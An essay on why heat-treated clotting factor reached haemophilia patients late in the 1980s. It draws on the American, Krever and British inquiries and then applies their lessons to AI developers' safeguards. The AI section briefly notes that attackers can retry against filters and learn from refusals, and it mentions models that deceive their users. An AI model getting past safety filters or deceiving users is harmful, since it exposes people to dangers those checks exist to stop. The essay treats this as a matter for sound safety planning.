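# Why firms delay deploying known safety fixes, and what that means for AI developers

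## Heat-treated clotting factor and the inquiries into its late arrival

In the early 1980s, clotting medicines made from pooled human blood plasma gave HIV and hepatitis to thousands of people with haemophilia, an inherited bleeding disorder. Heating the medicine during manufacture inactivated HIV. By February 1984 all four American manufacturers were licensed to sell a heated version, yet some Canadian patients were still getting the unheated product in the spring of 1985. Public inquiries in several countries later worked out who knew of the danger, what the change would have cost and who failed to insist on it.

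### Haemophilia and its treatment

People with haemophilia lack one of the proteins that blood needs to clot. About 85 percent of them have haemophilia A, a shortage of Factor VIII, and most of the others have haemophilia B, a shortage of Factor IX. The gene for Factor VIII is on the X chromosome, so nearly all patients are male. *HIV and the Blood Supply* (1995), the Institute of Medicine's report of the main American inquiry, reports that about 60 percent have the severe form, with less than 1 percent of normal clotting activity. These patients bleed without injury, mostly into joints and muscles, which causes pain and eventually disability. Bleeding into the brain causes most of the deaths. Haemophilia is rare; about 15,000 to 16,000 Americans and 2,500 Canadians had it.

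Treatment means supplying the missing protein from other people's blood. At first that took large volumes of whole blood or plasma, the liquid part of blood. In 1964 doctors learned to use cryoprecipitate, a residue rich in Factor VIII that stays undissolved when frozen plasma thaws. It came from a small number of donors. A few years later companies began refining cryoprecipitate into concentrate, a freeze-dried powder. It held many times as much clotting factor as the same volume of plasma, and a patient or parent could dissolve it in sterile water and inject it at home.

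Home treatment spread fast, and the Institute of Medicine credited it with better health and longer lives. These benefits also made bad news about concentrate hard to accept. Dr Mark Winter, whose evidence appears in the British Infected Blood Inquiry's *The Report* (2024), thought doctors had been unwilling to see hepatitis as a problem because concentrate had brought "such spectacular benefits".

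### How the viruses got in

A fractionator is a company or public plant that separates plasma into medicines. One donation contains very little clotting factor, so fractionators mixed plasma from 1,000 to 20,000 or more donors in a single batch. In the United States, most of the plasma came from people who sold it. A machine drew their blood, kept the plasma and returned the cells, and a healthy adult could sell plasma twice a week. Some collection centres were in prisons and other places where hepatitis was common. The Institute of Medicine found that fractionators began closing the prison centres in December 1982 and had shut essentially all of them by January 1984.

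The risk of contamination rises quickly with the number of donations in a pool. If a share *p* of donations carries a virus, the chance that a pool of *n* donations contains at least one infected donation is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In 1985, according to the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC), 0.04 percent of blood donations tested positive for HIV antibodies. At that rate, a dose from ten donors has a 0.4 percent chance of including an infected donation. The chance is 33 percent for a pool of 1,000 and above 99.9 percent for a pool of 20,000. These figures are only illustrative, because the CDC's rate comes from volunteers who gave whole blood after blood banks had asked people at high risk to stay away, and paid plasma donors may have differed. Someone who used cryoprecipitate several times a week would also be exposed to many donors over a year, but a single vial of concentrate could expose its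 user to more donors than years of cryoprecipitate.

Doctors had known since the 1940s that blood and plasma could transmit hepatitis, and from the early 1970s blood collectors tested donations for hepatitis B. The tests missed weak infections, and no test existed for another form, which doctors called non-A, non-B hepatitis until researchers identified the hepatitis C virus in 1988. By 1976 about 80 percent of people with haemophilia had antibodies that showed past infection with hepatitis B, though most of them had not become visibly ill.

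The Institute of Medicine concluded that regulators, manufacturers, doctors and patients came to regard hepatitis as an acceptable risk because they thought of it as a manageable complication of a very effective treatment. The Infected Blood Inquiry was harsher, judging that the belief that non-A, non-B hepatitis was mild rested on "assertion and/or wishful thinking". By 1978 several studies had linked the disease to lasting liver damage. Both conclusions can be true, because people can sincerely accept a risk that they haven't tried hard enough to measure.

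HIV spread the same way. It was in the North American blood supply by the late 1970s, infected donors could feel well for years, and blood banks had no test for it until 1985. The Institute of Medicine cited a December 1987 CDC estimate that about 9,465 of 15,500 Americans with haemophilia had caught it. In Canada, more than 700 people with haemophilia did. The Infected Blood Inquiry found that around 1,250 did in Britain, including about 380 children, and three quarters of those 1,250 people have since died.

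### What heating does and what it costs

Enough heat stops a virus from infecting anyone. Manufacturers had heated albumin, a plasma protein, since the late 1940s. The clotting protein factor VIII is more fragile, and the heat that disables a virus also destroys some of the protein. The solution was to add a stabiliser, such as sugar, to protect the protein and then heat it gently for many hours. Some German doctors worried that the stabiliser would protect the virus too.

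Each company arrived at its own recipe for heat-treated concentrate. The Institute of Medicine recorded these:

| Fractionator | What it heated | Temperature and time |
|---|---|---|
| Behringwerke | Liquid, with sucrose and glycine | 60 °C for 10 hours |
| Hyland | Dry powder | 60 °C for 72 to 74 hours |
| Armour | Dry powder | 60 °C for 30 hours |
| Alpha | Powder suspended in a solvent, heptane | 60 °C for 20 hours |
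| Cutter | Liquid | 60 °C for 10 hours |
| Cutter | Dry powder | 68 °C for 72 hours |

Differences in heating affected how safe the concentrate was. Armour heated its dry powder for the shortest time, and by 1988 the CDC had identified 18 people with HIV who had used only one manufacturer's concentrate, heated at 60 °C for 30 hours.

The main drawback of heat treatment was yield loss, the share of active clotting factor that heating destroys. If heating destroys a share *L*, a manufacturer needs 1/(1 − *L*) times as much plasma to fill the same number of vials. The German firm Behringwerke put its own loss at about 50 percent, which doubles the plasma needed. American manufacturers tested Behringwerke's method in their own laboratories and put the loss at 90 percent or more, which requires at least ten times the plasma. A 1982 result with sucrose as the stabiliser showed a loss of less than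 20 percent, which requires less than 25 percent more plasma. The Institute of Medicine could not explain why the companies' results for Behringwerke's method differed so much. It also reported that Behringwerke's product cost about ten times as much as unheated concentrate, but that figure and the 90 percent loss came from the same 1994 private communication, so they are not independent evidence.

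Plasma was scarce as well as expensive. Behringwerke made enough heated product for about 50 patients in 1981 and 100 in 1982, and German insurers paid for it only in special circumstances. Doctors also worried that heat might alter the shape of Factor VIII and cause a patient's immune system to attack it. Patients who have this reaction are very hard to treat. Alpha looked for signs of this change in its own heated product and found none.

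### Who was involved

Four companies made concentrate in the United States: Alpha Therapeutic, Armour Pharmaceutical, Cutter (owned by Miles Laboratories) and Hyland (a division of Travenol Laboratories that later records list as Baxter). They also supplied patients abroad, including in Germany, Canada and Britain. Behringwerke, a German pharmaceutical company, began work on heating in 1977, two years before Hyland.

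The Canadian Red Cross was a charity, not a firm. It collected blood from unpaid volunteers and distributed blood and concentrate to the country's hospitals. Elected volunteers controlled it, and from 1974 Canadian governments paid all the running costs of its blood service. In 1982 it collected only about half the plasma Canadian patients needed. It sent Canadian plasma to commercial fractionators for processing and bought additional concentrate that they had made from American plasma. It had no shareholders or profits to protect, so a profit motive cannot explain any delay on its part.

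Medicines needed a regulator's licence. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued licences; the CDC could investigate and warn but did not license products. In Canada, the regulator was the Bureau of Biologics, a small unit of the federal health department, and in Britain it was the Department of Health and Social Security.

Patients had their own societies: the National Hemophilia Foundation in the United States, the Canadian Hemophilia Society, and the Haemophilia Society in Britain. These societies took their medical advice largely from the specialists who prescribed concentrate. The American foundation's advisory council, for instance, drew most of its members from the haemophilia treatment centres.

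### From 1981 to 1986

Most of these dates come from the chronology that the Institute of Medicine compiled.

- May 1981: German authorities license Behringwerke's heated Factor VIII, a product meant to prevent hepatitis.
- June 1981: The CDC reports the first cases of the disease that doctors will name AIDS, in five gay men.
- July 1982: The CDC reports three cases in people with haemophilia and suggests that blood products may carry the cause.
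- January 1983: A CDC meeting in Atlanta on how to prevent AIDS ends without agreement.
- March 1983: The FDA licenses Hyland's heat-treated concentrate, the first in the United States.
- April 1984: American researchers announce that they have isolated the virus behind AIDS. A French team had isolated it the year before but could not yet prove that it caused the disease.
- October 1984: The CDC reports that heating concentrate inactivates HIV.
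- November 1984: The Bureau of Biologics tells the Canadian Red Cross to replace unheated concentrate as soon as possible.
- March 1985: The FDA licenses the first HIV tests for donated blood.
- July 1985: Canada completes its change to heat-treated concentrate.
- October 1986: Armour's heat-treated concentrate comes off the British market, five months after a report that dry heating at 60 °C might not inactivate HIV.

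### The three main inquiries

The American inquiry began when the Secretary of Health and Human Services asked the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, to investigate. A committee examined what evidence decision-makers had in the early 1980s and how they used it. It tested possible explanations against the record, including two about heating. The committee rejected the explanation that fractionators did no research on inactivating viruses in concentrate until AIDS appeared, but it could not reject the explanation that everyone responsible saw hepatitis as an acceptable risk.

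The Institute of Medicine's committee worked from interviews, court depositions, congressional hearings, internal memos and minutes. The Institute acknowledged that these came largely through requests and voluntary contributions. The committee's remit did not include declaring what people should have done at the time. Its chapter on heating relies on letters and interviews from 1994 and 1995, many of them from the fractionators, so its account of the companies' motives is based partly on their own recollections.

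Judge Horace Krever led Canada's inquiry, known as the Krever Commission, which began in late 1993 and reported in 1997. Its remit covered the organisation, financing and regulation of the whole Canadian blood system, including the contamination of the early 1980s. Krever's staff collected about 175,000 documents, and he heard 474 people over 247 days and compared Canada with seven other countries. Late in 1995 he warned 95 people, companies and governments that he might make findings against them. Some went to court to block such findings, and the last appeals failed in September 1997. Krever made findings of fact but declined to rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability.

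Britain waited longest for conclusions, which the Infected Blood Inquiry published in May 2024, some forty years after the events. The inquiry covered the whole United Kingdom from the founding of the National Health Service in 1948, and examined both how the infections happened and how governments treated the victims afterwards. It received more than 4,000 written statements, many from infected people and their families. The delay weakened the evidence, because documents had disappeared, important witnesses had died, and others remembered little without old papers to prompt them. Even so, the inquiry attributed more than 3,000 deaths to infected blood and blood products and concluded that the disaster "could largely, though not entirely, have been avoided".

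Hindsight complicates all three. The Institute of Medicine warned that the obstacles of 1983 look smaller to anyone who knows the outcome, and that witnesses reinterpret their own past without noticing. Memos and minutes from the time are therefore better evidence than later recollection, although officials wrote them partly to justify their decisions.

### The question for AI developers

An AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains and offers general-purpose AI models. These models are software that can answer questions, write programs and carry out long tasks. A safeguard is any measure the developer adds to a model or service to reduce harm, such as training the model to refuse requests for help with building a weapon, or running a second program that reads each request and blocks the dangerous ones. Safeguards have drawbacks, as heating did. The second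 program uses computing power on every request and will sometimes block a harmless one. Heat treatment became a known fix, meaning a measure so clearly needed, effective and available that whoever has it should be using it. Why do organisations that have a known fix delay using it, and do the causes that the inquiries found in the blood trade also affect AI developers in December 2026?

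## When a safety fix counts as known and available

Heat treatment did not become a known fix on any single day. Behringwerke was selling heated Factor VIII in Germany in 1981, a year before the CDC reported AIDS in anyone with haemophilia, and nobody could show that heat stopped HIV until the autumn of 1984. Anyone who blames an organisation for waiting has to say when waiting stopped being reasonable. Four tests help to fix that date:

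- **Danger:** good evidence exists that the present product harms people, with some idea of how often.
- **Effect:** the measure removes that particular harm, or most of it.
- **Supply:** the people who need the measure can get enough of it, at a price somebody will pay.
- **Side effects:** any harm the measure does is tolerable next to the harm it prevents.

A measure is late in development if it fails a test because nobody has done the research or built the plant, and late in deployment if it passes all four tests but people still go without it. Money and research priorities can speed up development, while orders, deadlines and recalls can speed up deployment. Heat treatment was late in both ways, and the delay in development probably caused far more deaths than the delay in deployment.

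### The danger in a pool of plasma

In *The Risk in Factor Concentrates*, a chapter of his commission's report, Krever (1997) applied the pool formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, to a range of infection rates. If one donor in 10,000 has HIV, the chance that all 20,000 donors to a pool are free of it is 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.14, so 86 percent of such pools contain infected plasma. With 2,000 donors, the figure is 18 percent.

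Most people with severe haemophilia used several batches a year, which raised their risk further. If a share *r* of batches is contaminated, someone who uses *k* batches is exposed to at least one contaminated batch with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵏ. Connaught, the only active Canadian fractionator, pooled plasma from about 7,500 donors. If one donor in 10,000 were infected, 53 percent of its batches would be contaminated, and a patient who used five of them would have a 98 percent chance of exposure. Smaller pools therefore helped occasional users much more than regular ones. Exposure did not always cause infection, because some contaminated batches held little virus and processing may have destroyed it.

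A transfusion journal had already published the same formula in 1980, applied to hepatitis. In July 1983 Michael Rodell, a vice-president of Armour, told an FDA advisory committee that four infected people could contaminate the world's entire supply of Factor VIII concentrate, because paid donors gave plasma forty to sixty times a year. John Derrick, an adviser to the Canadian Red Cross, attended the meeting and recorded the remark.

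Canadian officials counted AIDS cases instead. In March 1984 a federal health bulletin, in a passage the Red Cross had drafted, listed 21 American and two Canadian haemophilia patients with AIDS and reported "no conclusive evidence" of a direct link to concentrate. But AIDS usually appears years after infection, so the cases of 1984 reflected infections from much earlier. The bulletin also put the risk of getting AIDS from a blood transfusion at about two in a million. Nobody at the Red Cross or the federal health department worked out what that figure implied for batches of concentrate. As Krever pointed out, even that tiny risk required at least one infected donor, and one infected donor implied a risk of about 1 percent for each Connaught batch and 3 percent for each batch that Cutter made from Canadian plasma.

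The Red Cross said at times that concentrate was safer than cryoprecipitate, on the theory that a big pool would dilute the virus until it was harmless. Experience with hepatitis B had already shown that dilution was unreliable. By July 1985 more than 700 Canadians with haemophilia had HIV, but that month Martin Davey, the assistant national director of the Red Cross blood service, still said that having heated concentrate five years earlier would have prevented only three Canadian cases of AIDS.

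By this test, the danger was arguably known in December 1982. That month an FDA official asked the four American fractionators to stop using plasma from prisons and from the cities with the most AIDS, and all four agreed. The National Hemophilia Foundation advised doctors not to start newborns, new patients or people with mild haemophilia on concentrate. Krever thought the evidence already justified a printed warning on the product. After Rodell's remark in July 1983, little doubt remained. People could tell that concentrate was carrying the virus even though it was still unidentified.

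### Laboratory proof that heat worked

To prove that heating stopped hepatitis, fractionators had to inject heated concentrate into chimpanzees, which were scarce and expensive. The results could also be misleading. Armour's chimpanzee studies suggested that its process stopped non-A, non-B hepatitis but did not fully stop hepatitis B. In patients, however, dry heating did almost nothing against non-A, non-B hepatitis, although it worked much better against HIV. Whether a fix works therefore depends on which danger it is meant to prevent.

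Once researchers had isolated HIV, they could test heat on it directly. They added a known amount of virus to concentrate, freeze-dried and heated the mixture, then looked for live virus. They measured the reduction in logs, each of which is a factor of ten, so five logs is a 100,000-fold reduction. Many in the industry considered five logs enough, while Canada's Bureau of Biologics sought six.

Jay Levy and colleagues at the University of California published the first result in *The Lancet* on 29 September 1984. They found that long heating at 68 °C inactivated retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. They had tested a mouse virus rather than HIV, according to Benotto (2007), *Reasons for Judgment*, the Ontario ruling that acquitted Armour and four individuals of criminal charges. Steven McDougal and Bruce Evatt at the CDC tested HIV itself, and in October the CDC published their finding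 that no detectable virus remained after 24 hours at 60 °C. On 13 October the National Hemophilia Foundation's medical advisers, who had heard the results early, urged doctors to consider switching to heat-treated products, but noted that protection against AIDS was "yet to be proven". Most doctors who treated haemophilia had switched by the spring of 1985, and Evatt later testified that the change "stopped it cold".

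Heating passed the effect test for HIV in October 1984. Whether doctors needed to wait for that proof depends on the heated product's price, supply and risk. It makes sense to ask for strong evidence when a measure is expensive and scarce, because using it means giving up something else, but a reasonable chance of benefit should be enough when it costs little more than the existing product and probably does no harm. Heated concentrate moved from the first situation to the second between 1981 and 1984.

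### From fifty patients to a national supply

Behringwerke's 1981 product failed the supply test. It was a real fix for the patients it could reach, but it was very expensive and there was only enough for about 50 people, when some 15,000 Americans had haemophilia.

The Institute of Medicine recorded how long each American company waited for its licence:

| Fractionator | Applied | Licensed |
|---|---|---|
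| Hyland | June 1982 | March 1983 |
| Armour | December 1982 | January 1984 |
| Alpha | December 1982 | February 1984 |
| Cutter, heated as a liquid | August 1983 | January 1984 |
| Cutter, heated as a dry powder | November 1983 | February 1984 |

Armour and Alpha waited over a year for the FDA at this stage, while Cutter's dry process took three months. The FDA may have settled some of the questions by the time Cutter applied. The Institute thought that the companies and the FDA had moved quickly, which is generous to the FDA in the cases of Armour and Alpha.

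Not every patient could get heated concentrate as soon as it was licensed, because no company converted all its production at once and a new batch usually took about six months to make, test and release. But by August and September 1984, Cutter alone had more than 40 million units of heated Factor VIII in stock. That was as much as Canada used in a year, though Cutter had already promised much of it to other buyers. In late October, its product manager told the sales staff that Cutter could supply existing and new customers immediately. The price had also fallen. Behringwerke's heated concentrate had cost ten times as much as unheated, but in Canada heated concentrate now cost 19 to 25 percent more. Hyland's heated product had been licensed in Canada since November 1983.

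Heated concentrate therefore passed the supply test in North America by autumn 1984, around the time heating was proven to work against HIV.

### Good and bad reasons to wait

Shortage was the best reason to keep using unheated concentrate. Someone with severe haemophilia who bleeds into the brain may die without treatment, and a contaminated medicine can be better than none. The Canadian Red Cross was sometimes within days of running out of Factor VIII concentrate in 1983 and 1984, and Krever accepted that its managers were right to worry. But shortage justifies using the old product only until the new one can meet demand. After that, the old product should be kept in reserve, but Canadian patients went on receiving it.

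Many patients also had an alternative. Doctors in Calgary had advised their patients to stay on cryoprecipitate and frozen plasma, at first because of the risk of hepatitis. The Montreal immunologist Christos Tsoukas studied 372 people with bleeding disorders at eleven Canadian centres and found HIV in 20 percent of the Calgary patients and in 50 to 80 percent of those elsewhere. Among people with haemophilia A, 9 percent of those who had used only cryoprecipitate had HIV, compared with 84 percent of those who normally used concentrate. The second comparison exaggerates the benefit if people with milder disease, who needed less treatment, were more likely to use cryoprecipitate. The Calgary figure is better evidence because the doctors' advice there affected a whole clinic. Cryoprecipitate was inconvenient and did not suit everyone, but doctors could use it to reduce the danger while they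 waited for heated concentrate.

Doctors also feared, with reason, that heated concentrate would provoke inhibitors (antibodies against Factor VIII). In 1992 investigators in France and the Netherlands reported many inhibitors in patients who had used one European company's virus-inactivated concentrate. Such a fear is a good reason to run a trial and monitor the first patients closely. But Alpha's check had found no sign of inhibitors. By 1984 the alternative, unheated concentrate, had infected almost all its regular users, so an unconfirmed risk of inhibitors could no longer justify waiting.

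The third reason was that nobody had proved heating worked. On 28 September 1984 Derek Naylor, who ran blood products for the Canadian Red Cross, submitted an article to a haemophilia magazine. He wrote that the data were insufficient to recommend heated concentrate. That was defensible, because Levy's paper did not come out until the next day. Man-Chiu Poon, a Calgary doctor who had just visited the CDC, then wrote to Naylor and urged him to reconsider. Naylor and Derrick revised the article on 26 October but still called the evidence for heating "inconclusive". Three days later they told their director that a heat treatment that effectively inactivated retroviruses "is now available", but they let the article go to print without telling patients this.

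### Armour's 30 hours

Armour is the hard case because it did adopt the fix. It heated the powder at 60 °C for only 30 hours, less than half as long as Hyland did, but regulators in the United States, Britain and Canada licensed the product.

Armour had one strong reason to be confident in its heat treatment. On 29 November 1984 Evatt wrote to the company that the methods manufacturers already used against hepatitis should inactivate HIV. In August 1985 McDougal, Evatt and colleagues published their full results, estimating that dry concentrate at 60 °C lost one log of virus every 32 minutes, or 37 logs in 20 hours. At that rate Armour's 30 hours of heating would remove 56 logs. Two months later scientists from the CDC and the FDA estimated that a pool of plasma would contain about five logs of virus, so Armour's process appeared able to remove far more virus than a pool would contain.

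But nobody had measured a reduction of 37 logs. According to Armour, McDougal's method could not detect fewer than 100 viruses per millilitre. The rest of the figure came from assuming that the virus would keep dying at a constant rate. If some of the virus is harder to kill, the rate slows and the calculation greatly overstates the reduction. The CDC's first experiments also had not included any Armour concentrate.

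Armour hired Alfred Prince, a virologist at the New York Blood Center, to test its products, hoping for a reduction of four or five logs. In April 1985 he reported about three logs for the version that Armour would sell in Canada, some of which came from freeze-drying. Benotto put the result of the same experiment at only 1.5 or 2.5 logs. The Bureau of Biologics licensed the product a week after Prince's report, without having seen the report. Equipment failures ruined his next two studies. In August he told Armour that samples of two other Armour products still contained infectious virus after 30 hours of heating.

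Between July and December 1985, Armour also learned of five people who had tested positive for HIV after using its heated concentrate. Some of these cases were ambiguous. One patient had injected drugs, and some doctors thought dead virus in the concentrate might produce a positive test.

An Armour committee discussed Prince's results in October 1985. According to the minutes, members thought it "unwise" to tell the FDA before the company had done more tests of its own. They worried about losing contracts in Canada and France. One officer wanted to move to hotter, longer heating immediately, but others said the change would take too long and cost too much. The committee kept the 30-hour process and ordered more studies. The next month Armour refused to let Prince publish.

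Meloy Laboratories, an Armour affiliate, did the further studies. It found that heating for either 30 or 60 hours at 60 °C left a substantial amount of live virus, and that 72 hours at 68 °C worked much better. In February 1986 Armour decided to change to the hotter process. It also showed Meloy's data to an FDA official, who judged the existing process adequate. Armour's notes of that meeting do not mention Prince. Armour applied for a licence for the new process in October 1986 and received the licence in January 1987. It then sent its last four batches of 30-hour concentrate to Canada to fill a contract.

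In the autumn of 1987, Tsoukas's study found new HIV infections in six patients in the Vancouver area, five of them children, who had used only heated concentrate. The epidemiologist Robert Remis traced the infections to Armour's product. Inspectors found that the factory had followed its process correctly, so the process itself was at fault. Armour had tested every donor for HIV antibodies, but seven of the 2,000 or more donors to the pool were positive on a preliminary test when they donated again later. Remis concluded that the virus probably came from donors who had given plasma soon after infection, before their antibodies were detectable.

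Krever and Benotto disagreed about how much Armour should have understood. Krever wrote that Canadian regulations required companies to report information like Prince's. Benotto called Prince's studies "unreliable, confusing and inconclusive", noted that the New York Blood Center itself kept distributing Armour's concentrate, and found it reasonable for the company to trust the CDC. Prince had said publicly in 1995 that he did not consider Armour negligent.

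Neither Krever nor Benotto had all the evidence. Armour refused to provide witnesses to Krever, and at the trial nobody from Meloy explained its experiments, so Benotto did not consider them. Those experiments are the strongest evidence against Armour, because they came from its own affiliate and agreed with Prince's results. By February 1986 Armour knew that its process left live virus in test samples and that a better process existed. It did not know whether the remaining virus could infect a patient, because nobody knew how much HIV was needed to cause an infection. That uncertainty was a reason to give regulators all the results, including Prince's, and to move faster. Competitors were already selling concentrate heated for longer, and Armour took eight months to apply for a licence to do the same.

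### Judging decisions by what people knew

Benotto's ruling contains the strongest objection to judging past decisions in this way. The CDC was the leading authority on a new disease, and its scientists gave their best judgement. "To attack their conclusions twenty years later is to wrongly apply hindsight," Benotto wrote. The objection is right about facts that nobody had at the time. For instance, Krever's estimates of how many Canadian donors had HIV in each year come from a study that Remis finished in 1994, so an official in 1982 could not have used them.

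It is much weaker against records written at the time. Derrick recorded Rodell's warning in 1983, and Naylor and Derrick wrote in October 1984 that an effective heat treatment was available. A fair judgement can also include what a decision-maker could have learned by asking. In the spring of 1986, staff at the Bureau of Biologics read two letters in *The Lancet* about patients who had tested positive after using heated concentrate. The letters did not name the manufacturer, and Krever found that the Bureau made no effort to find out who it was.

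### How many infections faster action could have prevented

By the time heated concentrate passed all four tests, most of the people who used a lot of concentrate already had HIV. In 1994 researchers published a study of stored blood samples from five American treatment centres. Krever reported their results for people who used more than 20,000 units of Factor VIII concentrate a year:

| Date | Share with HIV | Progress of heat treatment |
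|---|---|---|
| Start of 1981 | Over 30 percent | No licensed product |
| Start of 1982 | Over 50 percent | Behringwerke supplying a small number of Germans |
| Start of 1983 | Over 80 percent | First American licence two months away |
| Summer of 1983 | Over 90 percent | Hyland licensed |
| Start of 1984 | Over 95 percent | Other American licences about to arrive |
| Start of 1985 | Almost 100 percent | Laboratory proof published |

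Even an instant switch in October 1984 would have come too late for these patients, but it could still have protected people who rarely used concentrate, children who had not started on it and many people with haemophilia B. When Tsoukas's Canadian study began in 1984, 174 of its 372 participants had HIV. Fourteen more tested positive before July 1985 and another five by May 1986. The participants were about a sixth of all Canadians with bleeding disorders, so those 19 later results suggest about 114 across the country. A faster switch could have prevented roughly that many infections at most, because a positive test could come more than six months after infection and some of these people must have caught HIV before the fix was available. Krever was still certain that some infections were avoidable.

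An Institute of Medicine committee concluded that companies could have developed heat treatment against hepatitis before 1980, and that this would have prevented many cases of AIDS. Heating had worked for albumin, another plasma product, but few people pressed for a safer concentrate because hepatitis was widely accepted as a risk of treatment. The main federal institute for blood research listed the problem as a priority in 1982, yet the committee found no evidence that it funded any work on inactivating hepatitis viruses in concentrate in 1982 or 1983. In the 1970s, Edward Shanbrom, who had helped invent Factor VIII concentrate, offered companies a way to kill viruses with detergent. They turned him down, partly because treating the plasma before separating it would have required new licences for every product they made from it. A solvent and detergent treatment later became one of the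 industry's standard methods.

The Institute's conclusion is plausible, but how many infections earlier work would have prevented is very uncertain. Behringwerke took four years to get from its first studies to a licence, and then supplied about 50 people. An American company on the same schedule would have had to start by 1976 to get a licence in 1980, and would still have had to solve the yield problem before it could supply the country. If it had done both, most of the regular users in the American study could have avoided HIV.

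### The four tests for an AI safeguard

An AI developer can estimate danger the way Canadian officials failed to. One model serves a huge number of customers, as one pool of plasma filled many vials, so a single flaw can reach all of them. If the resulting harm takes years to appear, or nobody can trace it to the model, counting confirmed victims will badly understate it. The developer would do better to measure how much the model helps with something dangerous and estimate how many people will ask for that help. The developer is also entitled to ask for evidence. Concentrate had visibly been giving people hepatitis for years, while some of the harms people fear from AI have never happened. For those, the test should require at least an experiment that shows how the harm could occur.

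To pass the effect test, a safeguard has to work on the developer's own model, in the form that customers use. Armour, by contrast, relied heavily on experiments with other companies' concentrate. Tests also have to be sensitive enough to find rare failures, because people can try again. If a filter misses one dangerous request in 1,000 and attempts are independent, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once, by the same formula that gives the risk in a pool of plasma. Real attackers may do better, since they can learn from each refusal. HIV could not adapt to the heating process in this way, so a developer has to repeat its tests more often than a fractionator did. As with hepatitis and HIV, success against one danger is not evidence about another, so a filter that blocks questions about weapons may do nothing about a model that deceives its user.

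Software is easier to supply in one respect, because copying a program costs almost nothing, but running it still costs money. A safeguard that works in a research demonstration can be in short supply, as Behringwerke's concentrate was in 1981, if the developer lacks the computing power to apply it to all its customers' requests. A method can also be available to one developer but not others if its inventor keeps the details secret.

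The side effects would include blocked harmless requests, slower answers and any loss of ability in the model. The developer should measure these and compare them with the harm prevented, as doctors had to compare the risk of inhibitors with the risk of HIV. If the developer only suspects a problem, it can try the safeguard on a small share of requests and set a date for a decision. In the meantime it can restrict the most dangerous uses of the model, as the Calgary doctors kept their patients on cryoprecipitate. A safeguard that has minor side effects and is easy to reverse needs less proof before adoption than one that makes the product much worse.

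## How unused stock delayed the change

An organisation that replaces a product usually still holds some of the old one, which gives it reasons to wait until that stock runs out. With blood products, there were three such reasons. Destroying unheated concentrate instead of using it would lose money. It could also leave patients without treatment if the heated product arrived late. And heated concentrate cost more, so every extra week on the old product saved money.

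Canadian figures show roughly how large the incentive to delay was. In 1985 Canadians used about 840,000 units of Factor VIII concentrate a week, and the Red Cross valued its unheated stock at ten cents a unit, so each week's delay avoided writing off about $84,000 of stock. If unheated concentrate also cost about ten cents a unit to buy, the 19 to 25 percent premium for heated concentrate would have added $16,000 to $21,000, bringing the cost of changing a week earlier to about $100,000 for the whole country.

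### The plan to finish the old concentrate

Krever's chapter *The Conversion to Heat-Treated Concentrates* (1997) reconstructs the Canadian changeover from memos and minutes. On 30 October 1984 Kenneth Poyser, who represented the Canadian Hemophilia Society, proposed that the Red Cross build up a reserve of at least three months' supply. He made the proposal to advisers of the Canadian Blood Committee, which set policy for the blood system and controlled its funding. It was a sensible request after two years of near-shortages. The advisers passed the motion and the committee agreed to it, but nobody specified that the reserve should be heat-treated.

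On 9 November the Bureau of Biologics warned Martin Davey of the Red Cross that it was about to call for heated concentrate. Davey told the bureau's Wark Boucher that the Red Cross would have as much as three months' supply of unheated concentrate, and noted that Boucher "agreed that the new policy will not prevent use of this material". Boucher later testified that he had meant the Red Cross could use the old product until heated concentrate arrived, but the Red Cross managers took his agreement as permission to use all of their stock.

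The bureau issued its directive a week later. On 20 November Derek Naylor of the Red Cross wrote that the timing of the change "depends on the amount of untreated factor VIII concentrate in inventory and in process". He thought the first heated deliveries could arrive by the end of February 1985 if the Red Cross asked for bids immediately. He gave the end of April as the date for phasing out unheated concentrate, when he expected it to run out.

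The next day the Red Cross telephoned Cutter to order another 2.8 million units of unheated concentrate. Cutter's note of the call survives in two versions. The original says Cutter could fill Canadian orders until the end of April with unheated "or HT" (heat-treated) concentrate, but with "HT not to be indicated anywhere". In the other version, someone has changed "or HT" to "not HT" and struck out the second phrase. So the Red Cross either wanted heated concentrate disguised as unheated or did not want it at all. Krever thought the Red Cross probably feared that patients who knew about heated concentrate would demand it before there was enough for everyone.

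That is an inference from a supplier's note, but the Red Cross did something similar a year later. In October 1985 Cutter offered to label its concentrate as made from plasma tested for HIV. Naylor asked it not to, because the Red Cross would still be distributing untested product for months. He expected to be ready for the new labels in July 1986.

The Red Cross was also slow to buy. On 29 November its officials told the Canadian Blood Committee that Hyland and Cutter could sell it heated concentrate immediately. But it did not ask for bids until 14 December, and those were for deliveries starting in April. It placed its first order outside those contracts, for four million units, on 19 December, and Cutter did not finish delivering them until the end of April. About 8.5 million more units of unheated concentrate, enough for ten weeks, arrived between mid-December and the end of April. Krever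 accepted that taking these deliveries was reasonable as insurance, provided the Red Cross meant to stop using the unheated concentrate once it had enough of the heated product.

### The conference of 10 December 1984

Naylor and his colleague John Derrick had suggested a conference to discuss whether to convert. Two doctors among the Canadian Blood Committee's advisers worried that a conference would cause delay and wanted simply to call for the change. By the time the conference met in Ottawa, the bureau had settled everything except the timing. Roger Perrault, the national director of the Red Cross blood service, had recommended inviting the American fractionators, but the committee had not invited them, so nobody there could say at first hand how soon they could deliver.

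Naylor presented a calculation of how long the stock of unheated concentrate would last. The Red Cross had 18,230,400 units in its warehouse, in its local centres and in process at Cutter and Connaught. Canadians were using 817,300 units a week, so the stock would last 22.3 weeks, or until about the start of May. Distribution of heated concentrate could begin then and finish within eight weeks, "once all untreated products have been utilized".

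This calculation shows when the old product would run out, not how soon anyone could get the new one. It also contradicts the rest of the plan, because if the unheated concentrate ran out by 1 May, there would be none to distribute over the next eight weeks.

Three doctors who represented national medical bodies criticized the plan to use up the old stock. Peter Koopmann of the Canadian Medical Association wanted heated concentrate as soon as possible, even if the Red Cross had to destroy what it had. Robert Card, who spoke for the Hemophilia Society as chair of its medical committee, proposed giving heated concentrate first to new and mild patients while those with severe haemophilia used up the old stock. He reasoned that heavy users had almost certainly been exposed to the virus already. That was probably true of most of them, but a test could check each patient, and by March 1985 Ontario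 doctors were giving heated concentrate first to patients who had tested negative.

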